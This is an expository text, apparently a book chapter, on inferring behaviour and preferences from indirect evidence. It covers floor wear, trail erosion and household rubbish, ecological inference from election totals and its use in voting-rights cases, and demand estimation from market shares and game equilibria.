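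Memory is also unreliable. In *Unobtrusive Techniques to Study Social Behavior in Parks* (Peine, 1984), the proceedings of a workshop, Geoffrey Godbey describes two studies that checked people's reports of how often they had taken part in a leisure activity over the past year. People often overestimated by 200% or 300%, so someone who had gone ten times might report thirty or forty. Visitors to a busy river, by contrast, reported only about half of their encounters with other groups.

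Traces can also mislead, and Webb and colleagues recommend combining methods that are likely to go wrong for different reasons. Residents of a dry town have a motive to hide their drinking from an interviewer. Counting the bottles in their dustbins doesn't rely on their answers, but some of the bottles may belong to guests. If both methods indicate heavy drinking, neither concealment nor guests' bottles can easily explain the result alone.

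### Turning wear into visits

Suppose a museum has two equally popular exhibits, one on hard tiles and the other on soft vinyl. The tiles lose 0.01 millimetres for every thousand visits and the vinyl loses 0.04. After a year, the tiles are 1 millimetre thinner and the vinyl is 4 millimetres thinner. Someone who compared only the wear would think the second exhibit was four times as popular. To estimate visits, the museum has to divide the wear by the *wear rate*, the amount of damage done by each visit:

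visits = total wear / wear per visit

This gives 1 / 0.01 = 100 thousand visits for the first exhibit and 4 / 0.04 = 100 thousand for the second. The museum could measure the wear rates by counting visitors for a few weeks, or avoid the problem by laying the same flooring at both exhibits. If it guesses a rate twice the true one, its estimate of the visits will be half the true number.

The wear rate depends on the visitors as well as the floor. One study in Peine's proceedings found that two passes of a snowmobile changed the snow as much as 50 passes by people on snowshoes. The same damage could therefore come from 100 snowshoers or four snowmobiles, and a park that didn't know the mix of visitors couldn't work out their number from the damage. At the chick exhibit, children may have shuffled about in one place while visitors elsewhere walked past, so some of the extra wear could reflect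 longer visits rather than more visits.

Dividing by a single rate also assumes that the thousandth visit does as much damage as the first. This is often false outdoors, where the first few walkers flatten the plants and later ones walk on ground that is already bare. *Trail deterioration as an indicator of trail use* (More, 1980) compared the width of bare ground on trails in an urban forest with counts from pressure plates. Wider trails tended to have more users, but width could separate only light use from heavy use, because moderately used trails looked much like heavily used ones. The paper recommends other ways of measuring use for managers who need finer distinctions.

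### Paths across the grass

A bare strip running diagonally across a lawn from a car park to a building entrance is easier to interpret than a worn floor, because the observer can still see the alternative. If a paved path goes around the lawn, the people who crossed the grass could have used it, so they evidently wanted something it did not offer, probably a shorter walk.

The strip does not show what proportion of people made that choice. Shoes mark grass much faster than concrete, so people who kept to the pavement left almost no marks. A hundred people a day could produce the same strip whether they were most of the building's visitors or a small minority. The width of a path is a poor guide even to the number of people who use it, as More's result shows. A planner deciding what to pave can learn from the grass where some people want to walk, but needs a counter to find out how many.

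Later walkers may also follow a path because it is already there. Their choices are then weaker evidence than the same number of separate decisions would be, as with Alice's habitual crossings of the corridor.

### What Tucson households said and what they threw away

The best-known study of accretion is the Garbage Project, which the archaeologist William Rathje founded at the University of Arizona in the 1970s. It grew out of a course in which students compared the contents of dustbins with stereotypes about different Tucson neighbourhoods. *From Tikal to Tucson* (1981), a profile of Rathje, describes how students and professionals opened bags of household rubbish at the city's sanitation yard and recorded each item's type, brand, cost and weight, and the neighbourhood it came from.

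Other social scientists had interviewed people in several of the same census tracts, the small areas the census uses. The three tracts with the lowest reported rates of beer drinking had the most discarded beer cans per household. The profile concludes that people drink more beer than they admit.

That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. *Incidence* normally means the share of people who drink at all, whereas the cans measure the total amount. Suppose 20 of the 100 households in one tract each drink 20 cans of beer a week. The tract discards 400 cans, or four per household. In another tract of 100 households, 60 drink five cans each, so the tract discards 300, or three per household. The first tract has fewer drinkers but more cans, even if everyone answers honestly. Election researchers face the same difficulty when they use an area's totals to infer what particular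 people did.

Later work by the project found a pattern across many products. People underreported alcohol and junk food and overreported fruit and diet soda, according to Phoenix New Times' *King of the Muck Rakers*. Rathje and his co-author Cullen Murphy call this the "Lean Cuisine syndrome". They also describe a "Good Provider syndrome", in which heads of households overstate how much food their families eat. These errors make the family look healthier or better fed, as one would expect if people wanted to make a good impression.

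Some of the difference may come from how households dispose of their waste. A crisp packet nearly always ends up in the bin, but an apple core might go on a compost heap. A household that composted its fruit waste would then seem to have exaggerated how much fruit it ate.

People do not always understate their drinking. In a study reported by Medical Xpress (2014), researchers put recycling bins on five floors of a residential centre and emptied them twice a week for 55 weeks. They collected 3,014 alcohol containers, which had held the equivalent of 14,103 standard drinks, or about 256 a week. The 174 residents who answered a survey had reported slightly more than this. They may have answered accurately but thrown a few containers away elsewhere or had some of their drinks in a bar. In either case, Tucson's results do not justify applying a fixed correction to what people say they drink.

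A household that tells an interviewer it eats fruit but throws away crisp packets may be hiding its tastes, or it may sincerely want to eat better and keep failing. The rubbish is better evidence of what the household ate than of the diet it would choose on reflection.

### Acts that leave no trace and traces that disappear

Two biases affect nearly every count of physical traces. *Selective deposit* means that some acts are more likely than others to leave a trace. *Selective survival* means that some traces are more likely than others to last until somebody counts them. A rough correction allows for both:

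number of acts = traces counted / (chance of leaving a trace × chance that the trace survives)

Estimating visitor numbers from a trail register depends on knowing what share of hikers sign it. Hikers are supposed to sign at the start of a route, but observers at five trailheads in the Selway-Bitterroot Wilderness, in the north-western United States, found that only 28% of visitors did so. At that rate, the best estimate from 280 entries is 1,000 visitors. A ranger who assumed that 70% had signed would estimate 400.

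The size of a dustbin can change what people put in it. Packaging World's *The size of the can counts* reports that when Tucson introduced larger carts, the rubbish from a sample of households rose by a third within a few months. Rathje thought part of the increase came from things that would not have fitted in smaller bins. Households with small bins, for example, tended to keep old paint tins until a special collection day, whereas those with large carts threw them in with everything else. A researcher who compared the bins before and after the change could easily mistake the extra rubbish for a sudden rise in consumption.

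Counts of leftover rubbish can mislead when some objects are worth picking up. In an experiment on littering at campgrounds in Washington State, researchers offered campers badges and comic books for collecting rubbish. Bottles with a refundable deposit needed no such incentive. Suppose people at a campground drop 100 deposit bottles and 100 cans, and others take away 90 of the bottles but only 20 of the cans. A researcher arriving later would find 10 bottles and 80 cans, and might conclude that campers much preferred cans. Dividing each count by the fraction that survived, 0.1 for bottles and 0.8 for cans, recovers the original 100 of each.

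The museum's tiles have the same problem. Each replacement removes six weeks of wear, so a visitor who inspected the floor just afterward would think nobody went to see the chicks. The measure works because the museum's staff know how often they have replaced the tiles.

The correction fails when either chance is zero. Beer drunk in a bar never reaches the household's dustbin, so sorting the rubbish cannot reveal it. In other cases, traces are the first sign of an activity. Researchers in Boston found beer cans, playing cards and cigarette ends behind schools, which is how they first learned that teenagers were gathering there at night.

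Records of use can avoid some of these problems. Webb and colleagues mention a study of library loans after television reached a community. Loans of fiction fell but loans of non-fiction did not, which suggests that television was replacing stories more than information. A website's log is more like the library's records than a worn floor, because it can show which account did what and when. But reading a post without clicking on anything may leave no public trace, and users can delete what they wrote. A count of only the remaining likes and comments is therefore subject to both biases.

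### Judging strangers by their rooms

A private room usually solves the problem of anonymity, because the observer knows whose it is. In *A room with a cue*, Gosling and colleagues (2002) asked observers to judge strangers' personalities from their rooms alone, using 94 offices in one study and 83 bedrooms in the other. The researchers compared these judgments with the occupants' self-ratings and with ratings by people who knew them. They also recorded physical features of each room to see which ones observers relied on and which were actually associated with a trait.

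Different observers formed similar impressions of the same occupant, and these impressions were partly accurate. They were most accurate for openness to experience, a trait that includes curiosity and a taste for new things. This makes sense if curious people fill their shelves with varied books and souvenirs. Kindness to colleagues may leave far fewer traces in an office.

Agreement between observers does not guarantee accuracy. If all observers believe that bare walls indicate an unfriendly person, they will all rate the owner of a bare room as unfriendly, even if friendly people have equally bare walls.

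Gosling and colleagues found that stereotypes about sex and race accounted for some of the observers' agreement and some of their accuracy. An observer who works out from a bedroom that its occupant is a woman may rate her according to beliefs about women in general. If those beliefs are roughly right on average, the ratings will be somewhat accurate, but the observer will misjudge any woman who doesn't fit them. Two women may also get similar ratings even though they keep their rooms very differently.

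The standard of comparison was also imperfect, because the occupants rated themselves on questionnaires, which have all the weaknesses that Webb and colleagues describe. Ratings from acquaintances help, since acquaintances have less reason to flatter the occupant. Occupants can also choose what visitors see, and Jara-Ettinger and Schachner note that people display objects at home and at work to show others who they are.

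Personality is also only loosely connected to the specific things a person wants. Knowing that Alice is open to experience might help a robot guess that she would enjoy an unfamiliar dish, but it would not help the robot decide where to put her mugs.

### From visits to liking

Even a perfect count of visits would not show what visitors preferred. The most worn floor in a museum may be in front of the ticket desk, where visitors have to queue. As with the vase, it matters how many people could have done otherwise.

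Suppose exhibit A stands beside the entrance, where 1,000 visitors pass it each day and 300 stop to look. Exhibit B is in a distant room that 200 visitors reach, and 150 of them stop. Twice as many people stop at A, but they are 30% of those who come near it, compared with 75% for B. The percentages give a fairer comparison, but an imperfect one, because people who walk to a distant room may be unusually interested in what it contains.

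Visitors can also stop at an exhibit without enjoying it. A study of park exhibits in Peine's proceedings found that visitors stayed for only 15% to 64% of the time they would have needed to read or hear the whole message. They would have worn the floor whether or not they paid attention. Nose prints on a glass case are somewhat better evidence of interest, because people have to lean in to leave them. A museum can dust the glass for prints and wipe it clean each night, and the height of the smudges gives a rough idea of the visitors' ages.

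Researchers can also change the options and see whether people's choices change. In a Utah forest, Hancock (1973) thinned the vegetation at campsites in four steps, from dense cover to almost none. Few campers had said they would accept less vegetation, but over a season campers responded more favourably to each reduction except the last. Hancock concluded that their stated opinions were a doubtful guide to what they preferred. Hancock watched which sites campers chose, but the same approach could work with traces, for example by moving an exhibit to a different room and measuring the wear again.

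Choices can also be misleading. Lee (1977) tried to measure how crowded wilderness visitors felt from how they greeted strangers on the trail and how far from other people they camped. Neither was related to what the visitors said about crowding. A hiker who felt crowded might still say hello out of politeness, and a tired group that arrived late might have had to take the last free campsite, next to everyone else.

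## Ecological inference from group totals to group preferences

Election results avoid many of the problems of worn floors and dustbins. Officials count every vote, so the total does not depend on how fast a surface wears or whether somebody has taken the bottles away. But voting is secret, and researchers studying how a particular group voted often have only the totals for areas where several groups live. They know how many votes a candidate received but not who cast them, just as the Tucson researchers knew how many beer cans a tract had thrown away but not who had thrown them away.

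*Ecological inference* uses totals for areas where groups are mixed to estimate how members of each group behaved. It is called "ecological" because the data describe places rather than people. Suppose an area has 100 voters, 60 of them in group A, and a candidate wins 70 votes.

| | Voted for the candidate | Voted against | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | ? | ? | 60 |
| Everyone else | ? | ? | 40 |
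| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Filling in any one of the four cells determines the other three. If all 60 members of group A voted for the candidate, so did 10 of the other 40 people. If only 30 members of A did, so did all 40 of the others. The totals are the same in both cases, but group A supported the candidate far more than the others did in the first case and far less in the second. Each additional area adds one result and two unknowns, so more areas cannot show how each group voted without an assumption that connects them.

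### The ecological fallacy

Checking whether a candidate does better in areas where a group is larger is a simple way to infer the group's preferences, but it can be misleading. William Ogburn and Inez Goltra used a similar method in 1919 to estimate how newly enfranchised women in Portland, Oregon, had voted in referendums, and they worried that it might mislead them. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) illustrates the problem with two precincts of equal size. In the first, 40% of voters are women and 40% of voters oppose a reform. In the second, both figures are 60%.

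All the women could have opposed the reform and all the men supported it. The totals would be the same if no women and two-thirds of the men opposed it in the first precinct, and a third of the women and all the men opposed it in the second. In that case, men would have opposed the reform at four times the rate of women.

The problem became widely known in 1950, when the sociologist W. S. Robinson published *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*. Using the 1930 US census, he calculated how strongly illiteracy correlated with race and with foreign birth, first for individuals and then for areas. A correlation of 1 is a perfect positive relationship, 0 is none, and −1 is a perfect negative one.

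| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | Nine regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black, or the share of people who were | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born, or the share of people who were | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

About 9.9% of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. Yet states with more foreign-born residents had less illiteracy, presumably because immigrants tended to settle where most native-born people could read. For race, the correlations across individuals and across states had the same sign, but merging the states into regions made the relationship look stronger, although the individuals were the same.

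The *ecological fallacy* is the mistake of assuming that a relationship between areas also holds between individuals. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives an example from the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a segregationist. Wallace did worse in South Carolina counties with more Black residents, but in North Carolina he did better in such counties, because white voters there were more likely to support him where more of their neighbours were Black. Inferring from the North Carolina results that Black voters favoured him would be an ecological fallacy. In a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted reported choosing Wallace.

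Robinson concluded that researchers should not use correlations between areas as substitutes for correlations between individuals. According to King, many social scientists then turned to surveys and gave up on questions they could not answer with surveys. Historians can no longer survey Germans about why they voted for the Nazi party in 1930, for example, so they have to work from district totals.

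### What the totals rule out

In 1953, Duncan and Davis pointed out that the totals at least exclude some answers. If group A makes up a share x of the voters and the candidate wins a share t of the votes, A's support must lie between

lowest = max(0, (t − (1 − x)) / x)

highest = min(1, t / x)

In the *method of bounds*, the lowest value is group A's support if everyone outside the group voted for the candidate, and the highest is its support if nobody outside the group did.

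Suppose group A makes up 90 of 100 voters and the candidate gets 55 votes. The other ten voters cast at most ten of these, so between 45 and 55 came from A. A's support is therefore between 45/90 and 55/90, or 50% and 61%. If A has only 40 of the 100 voters, the other 60 could have cast all 55 votes, or all 40 members of A could have voted for the candidate, so A's support could be anything from 0 to 100%.

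The bounds need no assumption about how people behave, so they are correct whenever the counts are. They are narrow for a group that makes up most of an area's population but often useless for a small one. In the first example, anywhere from none to all of the ten people outside A might have voted for the candidate.

King's main example is the 1990 election in Ohio's House District 42, which had 55,054 Black and 25,706 White residents of voting age. The Democratic candidate, who was Black, won 19,896 votes. Either group was large enough to have cast all of them, so going by the district's totals alone, Black voters could have cast anywhere from 0 to 19,896. Nobody familiar with Ohio politics would take 0 seriously.

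### Goodman's regression and the constancy assumption

Leo Goodman's regression, which also dates from 1953, gives a single estimate for each group. It starts from an equation that is always true:

t = a × x + b × (1 − x)

Here a is the candidate's support in group A and b is the support among everyone else. If a and b are the same in every area, plotting the candidate's vote share against group A's share of the voters gives a straight line. The line's height is a where group A makes up all of the voters and b where it makes up none.

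Suppose group A makes up 20% of voters in one area, where a candidate gets 30% of the vote, and 60% in another, where the candidate gets 70%. A straight line through these two points rises by one percentage point of the vote for each percentage point of A. Extending it in both directions gives estimated support of 110% in group A and 10% among everyone else. These estimates reproduce both areas' totals exactly, but the first is impossible because a group's support can't exceed 100%.

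The mistake is the *constancy assumption*, that each group votes the same way in both areas. Suppose the candidate has 90% support in group A everywhere, but everyone else's support is 15% in the first area and 40% in the second. The totals are still 30% and 70%. Goodman's regression does not account for the change among everyone else, so it attributes the whole increase to the larger share of people in A. Goodman warned against taking constancy for granted.

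With many areas, a weaker version of the assumption is enough. A group's support may vary from place to place, as long as the variation is unrelated to the group's share of the voters. Even then, chance can produce an impossible estimate, especially for a small minority. If no area is more than 20% A, for example, the line has to extend far beyond the data to reach 100% A.

In a 1994 court case about Ohio's districts, an expert witness for the plaintiffs made the impossible estimate that 109.63% of Black voters in District 42 had voted for the Democrat in 1990. King, a consultant to the state, lists all 23 of the witness's estimates for contests between a Black Democrat and a White Republican, and 13 are above 100%. The same assumption had produced the other ten, so being possible did not make them more trustworthy.

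The *neighbourhood model* assumes the opposite, that the groups within an area all vote alike. If an area has 100 Hispanic and 400 other voters, and a Hispanic candidate gets 90 votes, the model assigns a fifth of those votes, or 18, to Hispanic voters. The table shows the results of all three methods for the pair of areas above, assuming they have equal numbers of voters.

| Method | Assumption | Support in A | Support among everyone else |
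|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | None | 38% to 100% | 17% to 58% |
| Goodman's regression | Each group votes the same way in both areas | 110% | 10% |
| Neighbourhood model | Both groups in an area vote alike | 60% | 43% |

The second and third rows use the same totals, so their results differ only because of their assumptions. The neighbourhood model cannot show a division between neighbours because it assumes there is none.

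### King's method and the argument about it

King's method uses the results from all the areas to estimate each group's support within each area's bounds. In the area that is 60% A and gives the candidate 70% of its votes, support could be 100% among A and 25% among everyone else, 50% among A and 100% among everyone else, or any pair on the line between these two. King assumes that the true pairs in all the areas come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0% and 100%.

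A computer finds the distribution that makes the observed totals most probable, then uses it to weight the possible pairs in each area. If A's support is usually high under this distribution and everyone else's is usually around 30%, the pair 97% and 30% gets much more weight than the pair 50% and 100%. Shah and colleagues' robot did something similar with a single room when it weighted all the pasts that could have led to the state it found.

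King tested the method on data with known answers, including Black and White voter registration in the southern states in the 1960s and poverty among men and women in South Carolina. He reported that it gave accurate answers and realistic estimates of its uncertainty, even where older methods gave impossible results.

Statisticians led by David Freedman disagreed. In their review *On “Solutions” to the Ecological Inference Problem* (2009, first published in 1998), they also applied King's method to data with known answers. Its estimates were far from the truth, and the checks meant to warn users of this were unreliable. Goodman's regression gave similar estimates, while the neighbourhood model was more accurate. King welcomed the criticism in *The Future of Ecological Inference Research* (1999), but his reply that it misrepresented some of his points did not persuade his critics.

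Kuriwaki and McCartan's analysis helps explain how the two sides could get such different results. They show that King's basic model relies on the same assumption as Goodman's regression, that a group's average support is unrelated to its share of an area's voters. Keeping every estimate within its bounds often reduces the error but does not remove the bias when that assumption is false. King's model should therefore do well on some datasets and badly on others. The same is true of the neighbourhood model, and its success in the statisticians' tests is a poor reason to use it where the groups probably do vote differently.

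### Comparing similar areas

Researchers can weaken the constancy assumption by comparing only areas that are alike in other ways. Kuriwaki and McCartan write the condition as

E[support | Z, x, N] = E[support | Z]

E is the expected value, and "support" is each group's support for the candidate in an area. Z is a list of the area's recorded characteristics, or *covariates*, such as its income or distance from a city. As before, x describes the groups' shares of the voters, and N is the number of people. The condition requires that, among areas with the same covariates, neither the mix of groups nor the number of people helps predict how each group votes.

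Suppose the first area in the earlier example is rural and the second is urban, and we add one more of each. All four areas have the same number of voters.

| Area | Share of voters in A | Candidate's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| First rural area | 20% | 30% |
| Second rural area | 40% | 45% |
| First urban area | 60% | 70% |
| Second urban area | 80% | 80% |

A single line through all four points gives 100% support in A and 12.5% among everyone else. Both figures are possible, so the researcher would have no reason to suspect a problem from them. Separate lines for rural and urban areas give 90% for A in both, but 15% for everyone else in rural areas and 40% in urban ones. Averaged over everyone outside A, support is 22.5%. If the separate lines are right, the single line overstated the gap between the groups by 20 percentage points.

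In general, the researcher fits a regression in which each group's support can vary with the covariates, predicts how each area would vote if it contained only one group, and averages these predictions, weighting each area by the number of that group's members who live there. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (McCartan and Kuriwaki, 2025) develops a version that allows covariates to have nonlinear effects, gives a range of likely values for each area, and estimates how much an unrecorded characteristic could change the results.

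Covariates cannot help if they leave too little variation in the mix of groups. If every urban area in the example had been 60% A, there would have been no urban line to extend. Kuriwaki and McCartan consider comparing southern counties in 1968 that had similar shares of enslaved people in 1860. Among such counties, white support for Wallace might well be unrelated to the 1968 Black population, but their Black populations would be so similar that the estimates would be very unstable. Estimates of how men and women vote have the same weakness, because nearly every area has about as many women as men.

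The totals cannot prove that the condition holds. Surveys can provide some of the missing information, as the one about Wallace did, and Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest combining surveys with area totals. But people who answer surveys may differ from those who do not, and may misreport their votes. King considers surveys especially untrustworthy in elections where race is a major issue.

### Tests with known answers

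Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on North Carolina's public register of voters, which records each person's race and party. They added up the records for each of 2,465 precincts, gave the methods only these totals, and compared the estimates with the full register. Party registration is closely related to how people vote, though not identical to it.

In reality, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of White voters had registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method estimated a gap of 72 points because its estimate was about 12 points too high for Black voters and six too low for White voters. Adding covariates such as age, income, education and distance from a city reduced the error in the gap by about six points. In one test, a popular method designed for several parties at once was wrong by more than 40 points for Black Democrats when the researchers treated Libertarians,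 only 0.6% of registered voters, as a separate category.

All the methods exaggerated the difference between Black and White voters, partly because Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more likely to be Democrats than those in mixed ones. The heavily Black precincts are closest to the imaginary all-Black precinct at the end of the line, so they strongly influence the line's slope. It is much more certain that a large gap exists than how large it is. Omitting any one of the covariates would have changed the estimate by less than ten points, and Kuriwaki and McCartan could not think of an unrecorded characteristic strong enough to eliminate the gap.

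Their other test concerned *ticket splitting*, voting for different parties' candidates on the same ballot. The groups were the people who voted for each presidential candidate. In anonymous records of individual 2020 ballots from 63 congressional districts, 5.2% of those who voted for a major-party presidential candidate chose the opposite party for the House. Most estimates from precinct totals were too low, typically by two or three percentage points.

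In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters also voted for the Republican congressman, Michael Gallagher. A simple regression estimated 9%, and implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters had voted for Gallagher. Biden's supporters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for Biden, and the same was true of Trump's supporters in his strongest precincts. The most one-sided areas therefore skewed the estimates here too, making each party's voters look more loyal than they were. Adding covariates helped only modestly, because the problem came from the mix of voters itself.

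### Racially polarised voting in American courts

These errors matter because American courts have long used such estimates to decide whether electoral districts are lawful. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act protects minority voters' opportunity to elect representatives of their choice. In *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), the Supreme Court required people challenging a map to show that the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonable district, that its members voted together, and that the majority voted as a bloc that usually defeated the minority's preferred candidates.

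The second and third conditions describe *racially polarised voting*, in which racial groups consistently support different candidates. Ballots do not record race, so expert witnesses estimated each group's votes from precinct results and census figures. King notes that the Court accepted a version of Goodman's regression for this purpose in *Gingles*. Statisticians soon questioned its use. David Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990) argued in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights* that the evidence in a case about Los Angeles County did not support the regression's assumptions. They had consulted for the county's law firm.

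The U.S. Supreme Court changed the law on 29 April 2026 in *Louisiana v. Callais*. Louisiana had redrawn its congressional map to include a second mostly Black district after a judge found that its previous map probably violated Section 2. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Section 2 had not required the second district and that the state's use of race to draw the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

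The Court kept the three *Gingles* conditions but made them harder to meet. Challengers must now show that party affiliation cannot explain the racial difference in voting. The evidence against Louisiana's earlier map failed this test because it showed only that Black and White voters consistently supported different candidates. Any alternative map that challengers propose must also achieve the state's political goals, and they cannot use race to draw it. The evidence as a whole must strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

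Suppose that 90 of 100 Black voters and 20 of 100 White voters are Democrats, and that everyone votes for their own party's candidate. The Democrat gets 90% of the Black vote and 20% of the White vote, a gap of 70 points, but within each party Black and White voters vote the same way. An ecological estimate of 90% and 20% would be exactly right, yet under the new rule in *Callais* it would not establish racially polarised voting.

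Controlling for party in this sense differs from adding covariates to an ecological regression. Covariates are meant to improve the estimate of how Black and White voters voted, whatever their reasons. The Court asks whether Black and White voters who support the same party vote differently. Answering this requires estimating the votes of four groups instead of two from the same precinct totals.

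The majority argued that federal courts do not hear complaints about maps drawn for party advantage, and that without the rule people could present such a complaint as one about race. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, replied that race and party coincide almost everywhere that Section 2 still matters. In her view, a state could now split up a united Black community and defend the map as partisan. The two sides largely agree that race and party are often hard to separate statistically, but they disagree about who should lose the case when that happens.

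The Congressional Research Service, in *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), concluded that *Callais* significantly narrowed the circumstances in which people can bring these challenges. The decision also affected cases already under way. Bedillion (2026), in *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*, reports that Black voters in Mississippi had won a ruling that should have led to special elections for the state's supreme court under new maps. *Callais* undid that victory, but the plaintiffs intend to continue.

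### Votes and preferences

Even a perfect estimate of how a group voted would not show what its members wanted, because they could choose only among the candidates on the ballot. If a candidate runs unopposed and wins every vote, the result doesn't show whether anyone would have preferred somebody else. The voters had no opportunity to produce a different result, just as Alice has no opportunity to affect the vase in a room she never enters.

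The Biden voters who chose Gallagher did have an alternative, but their reasons are still uncertain. They may have recognised the name of a sitting congressman, thought he was the better candidate, or liked that he was more moderate than Trump. These explanations predict different votes once he leaves office, and only some of them suggest that these voters like Republican policies at all.

People may also stay at home. In Ohio's District 42, 49,928 of the 80,760 voting-age residents did not vote in the 1990 contest. Some may have been content with either candidate, others may have disliked both, and others may have been unable to get to the polls. An estimate of how each group's voters divided between the candidates therefore leaves out the preferences of most voting-age residents.

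The choice of candidates can also hide a disagreement between groups. Suppose most Black voters and most White voters support the same Democrat against an unpopular Republican. An accurate estimate would show little polarisation, although the two groups might have divided sharply over a different Democrat. The U.S. Supreme Court recalled in *Callais* that very few White voters in the area at issue in *Gingles* chose a Black candidate, even in Democratic primaries. The results could not have revealed this if only White candidates had run.

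## Outcomes produced by many people at once

An election result is a sum of individual votes, since one person's vote doesn't stop anyone else from voting as they like. In many other shared outcomes, one person's choice restricts another's. If Alice takes the last space in a car park, Bob has to park in the street, and an observer who considered only Bob's car might conclude that he likes parking there. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that Deep RLSP, their method for simulating the past, has this weakness because it assumes that one person produced the state of the world. They expect that realistic environments, where many people act at once and limit what the others can do, will require new algorithms.

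### Tastes from market shares

Economists often have to infer what buyers like from sales totals alone. Suppose 1,000 people visit a shop that sells two drinks, A and B. Of these, 300 buy A, 100 buy B and 600 buy neither, so the shares are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The *multinomial logit* model gives each drink a mean utility δ, its average appeal to the shoppers, and adds a random amount for each shopper's own taste. The share of shoppers who buy drink j is then

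s_j = exp(δ_j) / (1 + exp(δ_A) + exp(δ_B))

This is the formula for a Boltzmann-rational agent, with 1 standing for the option of buying nothing, whose utility the model sets at 0. Dividing a drink's share by s₀, the share of shoppers who buy nothing, cancels the denominator, so

δ_j = ln s_j − ln s₀

A's mean utility is ln(0.3/0.6), or about −0.69, and B's is ln(0.1/0.6), or about −1.79. The difference is ln 3, or about 1.1, in A's favor. Economists call this calculation *inverting* the market shares.

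The calculation requires knowing how many people might have bought a drink. If another 1,000 people walked past the shop and we count them as potential buyers, A's mean utility falls to −1.67, although its lead over B stays the same. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) points out that researchers often make an ad hoc assumption about the number of potential buyers. The paper instead starts from a range of believable values for the share of people who buy nothing, and derives a range of answers.

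A's lead also depends on both drinks having been available to every shopper. Suppose B was often out of stock, and only half the shoppers found any. Then 100 of the 500 people who could have bought B did so, or 20%. The table shows how the answer changes, assuming the shoppers who found B had the same tastes as those who didn't.

| Shoppers who found B in stock | Share of them who bought B | A's lead over B in mean utility |
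|---|---|---|
| All | 10% | 1.10 |
| Half | 20% | 0.29 |
| A quarter | 40% | −0.69 |

All three rows fit the same sales figures, but B is the more popular drink in the last one. A's sales are misleading too, because some of the people who bought A had wanted B. If half of the shoppers found B in stock, 27% of that half bought A, compared with 33% of those who found B's shelf empty.

*Demand Estimation Under Incomplete Product Availability* (Conlon and Mortimer, 2008) studied the errors that stock-outs cause in demand estimates, using 54 vending machines that reported their sales and stock every four hours for a year. Accounting for empty slots increased the estimate of profit lost to stock-outs by 8% to 12%.

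Whoever refills the machine can often see that a product sold out, but not when. In *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026) give an example with eight customers and three products, two of which sell out. The purchases could have happened in 1,680 orders, and the order determines which products were left for later customers. The likelihood of the final stock is a sum over all these orders, much as Shah and colleagues summed over every past that could have produced the state of a room.

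Wang and colleagues avoid listing the orders. They imagine that each product has a clock that rings at random, more often for more attractive products, and that each ring sells one unit until none are left. Another clock counts the customers who buy nothing. Because the clocks run independently, the sum reduces to a single integral for any number of products.

In simulations where about a quarter of products sold out in each period, estimates of the products' attractiveness that ignored stock-outs were off by 13% to 17%. When half sold out, the errors were 27% to 33%, and adding more periods of data did not reduce them. The new method's errors stayed below 4%, but the simulated customers behaved exactly as the method assumes.

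### Buyers with different tastes

The simple model also gives implausible predictions about what people would buy instead. *Automobile Prices in Market Equilibrium* (Berry, Levinsohn and Pakes, 1995) gives the example of a cheap Yugo and an expensive Mercedes with equal market shares. If BMW raised its price, the model would predict equal increases in demand for both, though someone who gives up on a BMW probably wants another large car.

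Berry and colleagues therefore let tastes for size, power and fuel economy vary from person to person. They do not need to know who bought which car. For each guess about how widely tastes vary, a computer simulates a population of buyers and finds the mean utility of each car that would reproduce the observed market shares.

It is also hard to infer how much buyers care about price, because makers charge more for cars with attractive qualities that are missing from the researchers' data. These cars sell well despite their higher prices, as if buyers hardly minded the price. In a simple regression on 20 years of American data, demand for 1,494 of 2,217 models responded so little to price that the makers could have earned more by charging more.

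Berry and colleagues corrected for this with *instruments*, variables that are related to a car's price but, by assumption, not to its hidden qualities. The number of implausible models fell to 22, and to zero when they also let tastes vary. In the full model, adding $1,000 to the price of a Mazda 323 increases the market share of the similar Nissan Sentra by about 0.7% and has almost no effect on BMW's. These results are much more believable, but nobody could check them against the buyers' actual tastes.

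### Working back from an equilibrium

The buyers in this model do not care what other buyers do, but the car makers care what their rivals charge. Berry and colleagues therefore assume that prices are in a *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could do better by changing only their own choice. *Inverse game theory* starts from an outcome, such as these prices, and looks for the rewards that would make it an equilibrium.

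Suppose 100 drivers choose between a coast road with a view and an inland road. Each road takes ten minutes, plus 0.2 minutes for every driver on it. Sixty drivers choose the coast road, which takes 22 minutes, and 40 choose the inland road, which takes 18. In a logit model, these shares imply that the coast road's utility is higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, even though it takes four minutes longer. If each minute lowers a driver's utility by 0.1, the view must add about 0.81. An observer who ignored the congestion would estimate the view's value at 0.41, about half the correct figure.

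Besides the usual problem that different rewards can explain the same behaviour, the same rewards can produce several equilibria. British drivers keep left to avoid crashes, and they would keep right for the same reason if everyone else did. The custom is therefore no evidence that they like the left. According to *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025), such problems generally make methods based on Nash equilibrium ill-posed. The paper instead uses a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which everyone is Boltzmann-rational, like the drivers in the road example. In the competitive games it studies, each set of rewards then has only one equilibrium.

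Real behaviour is rarely in perfect equilibrium, so Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, look for the rewards under which people could gain the least, in total, by each changing only their own choice. In tests on a model of competing firms, their method remained accurate with noisy data, while an older group of methods produced degenerate estimates.

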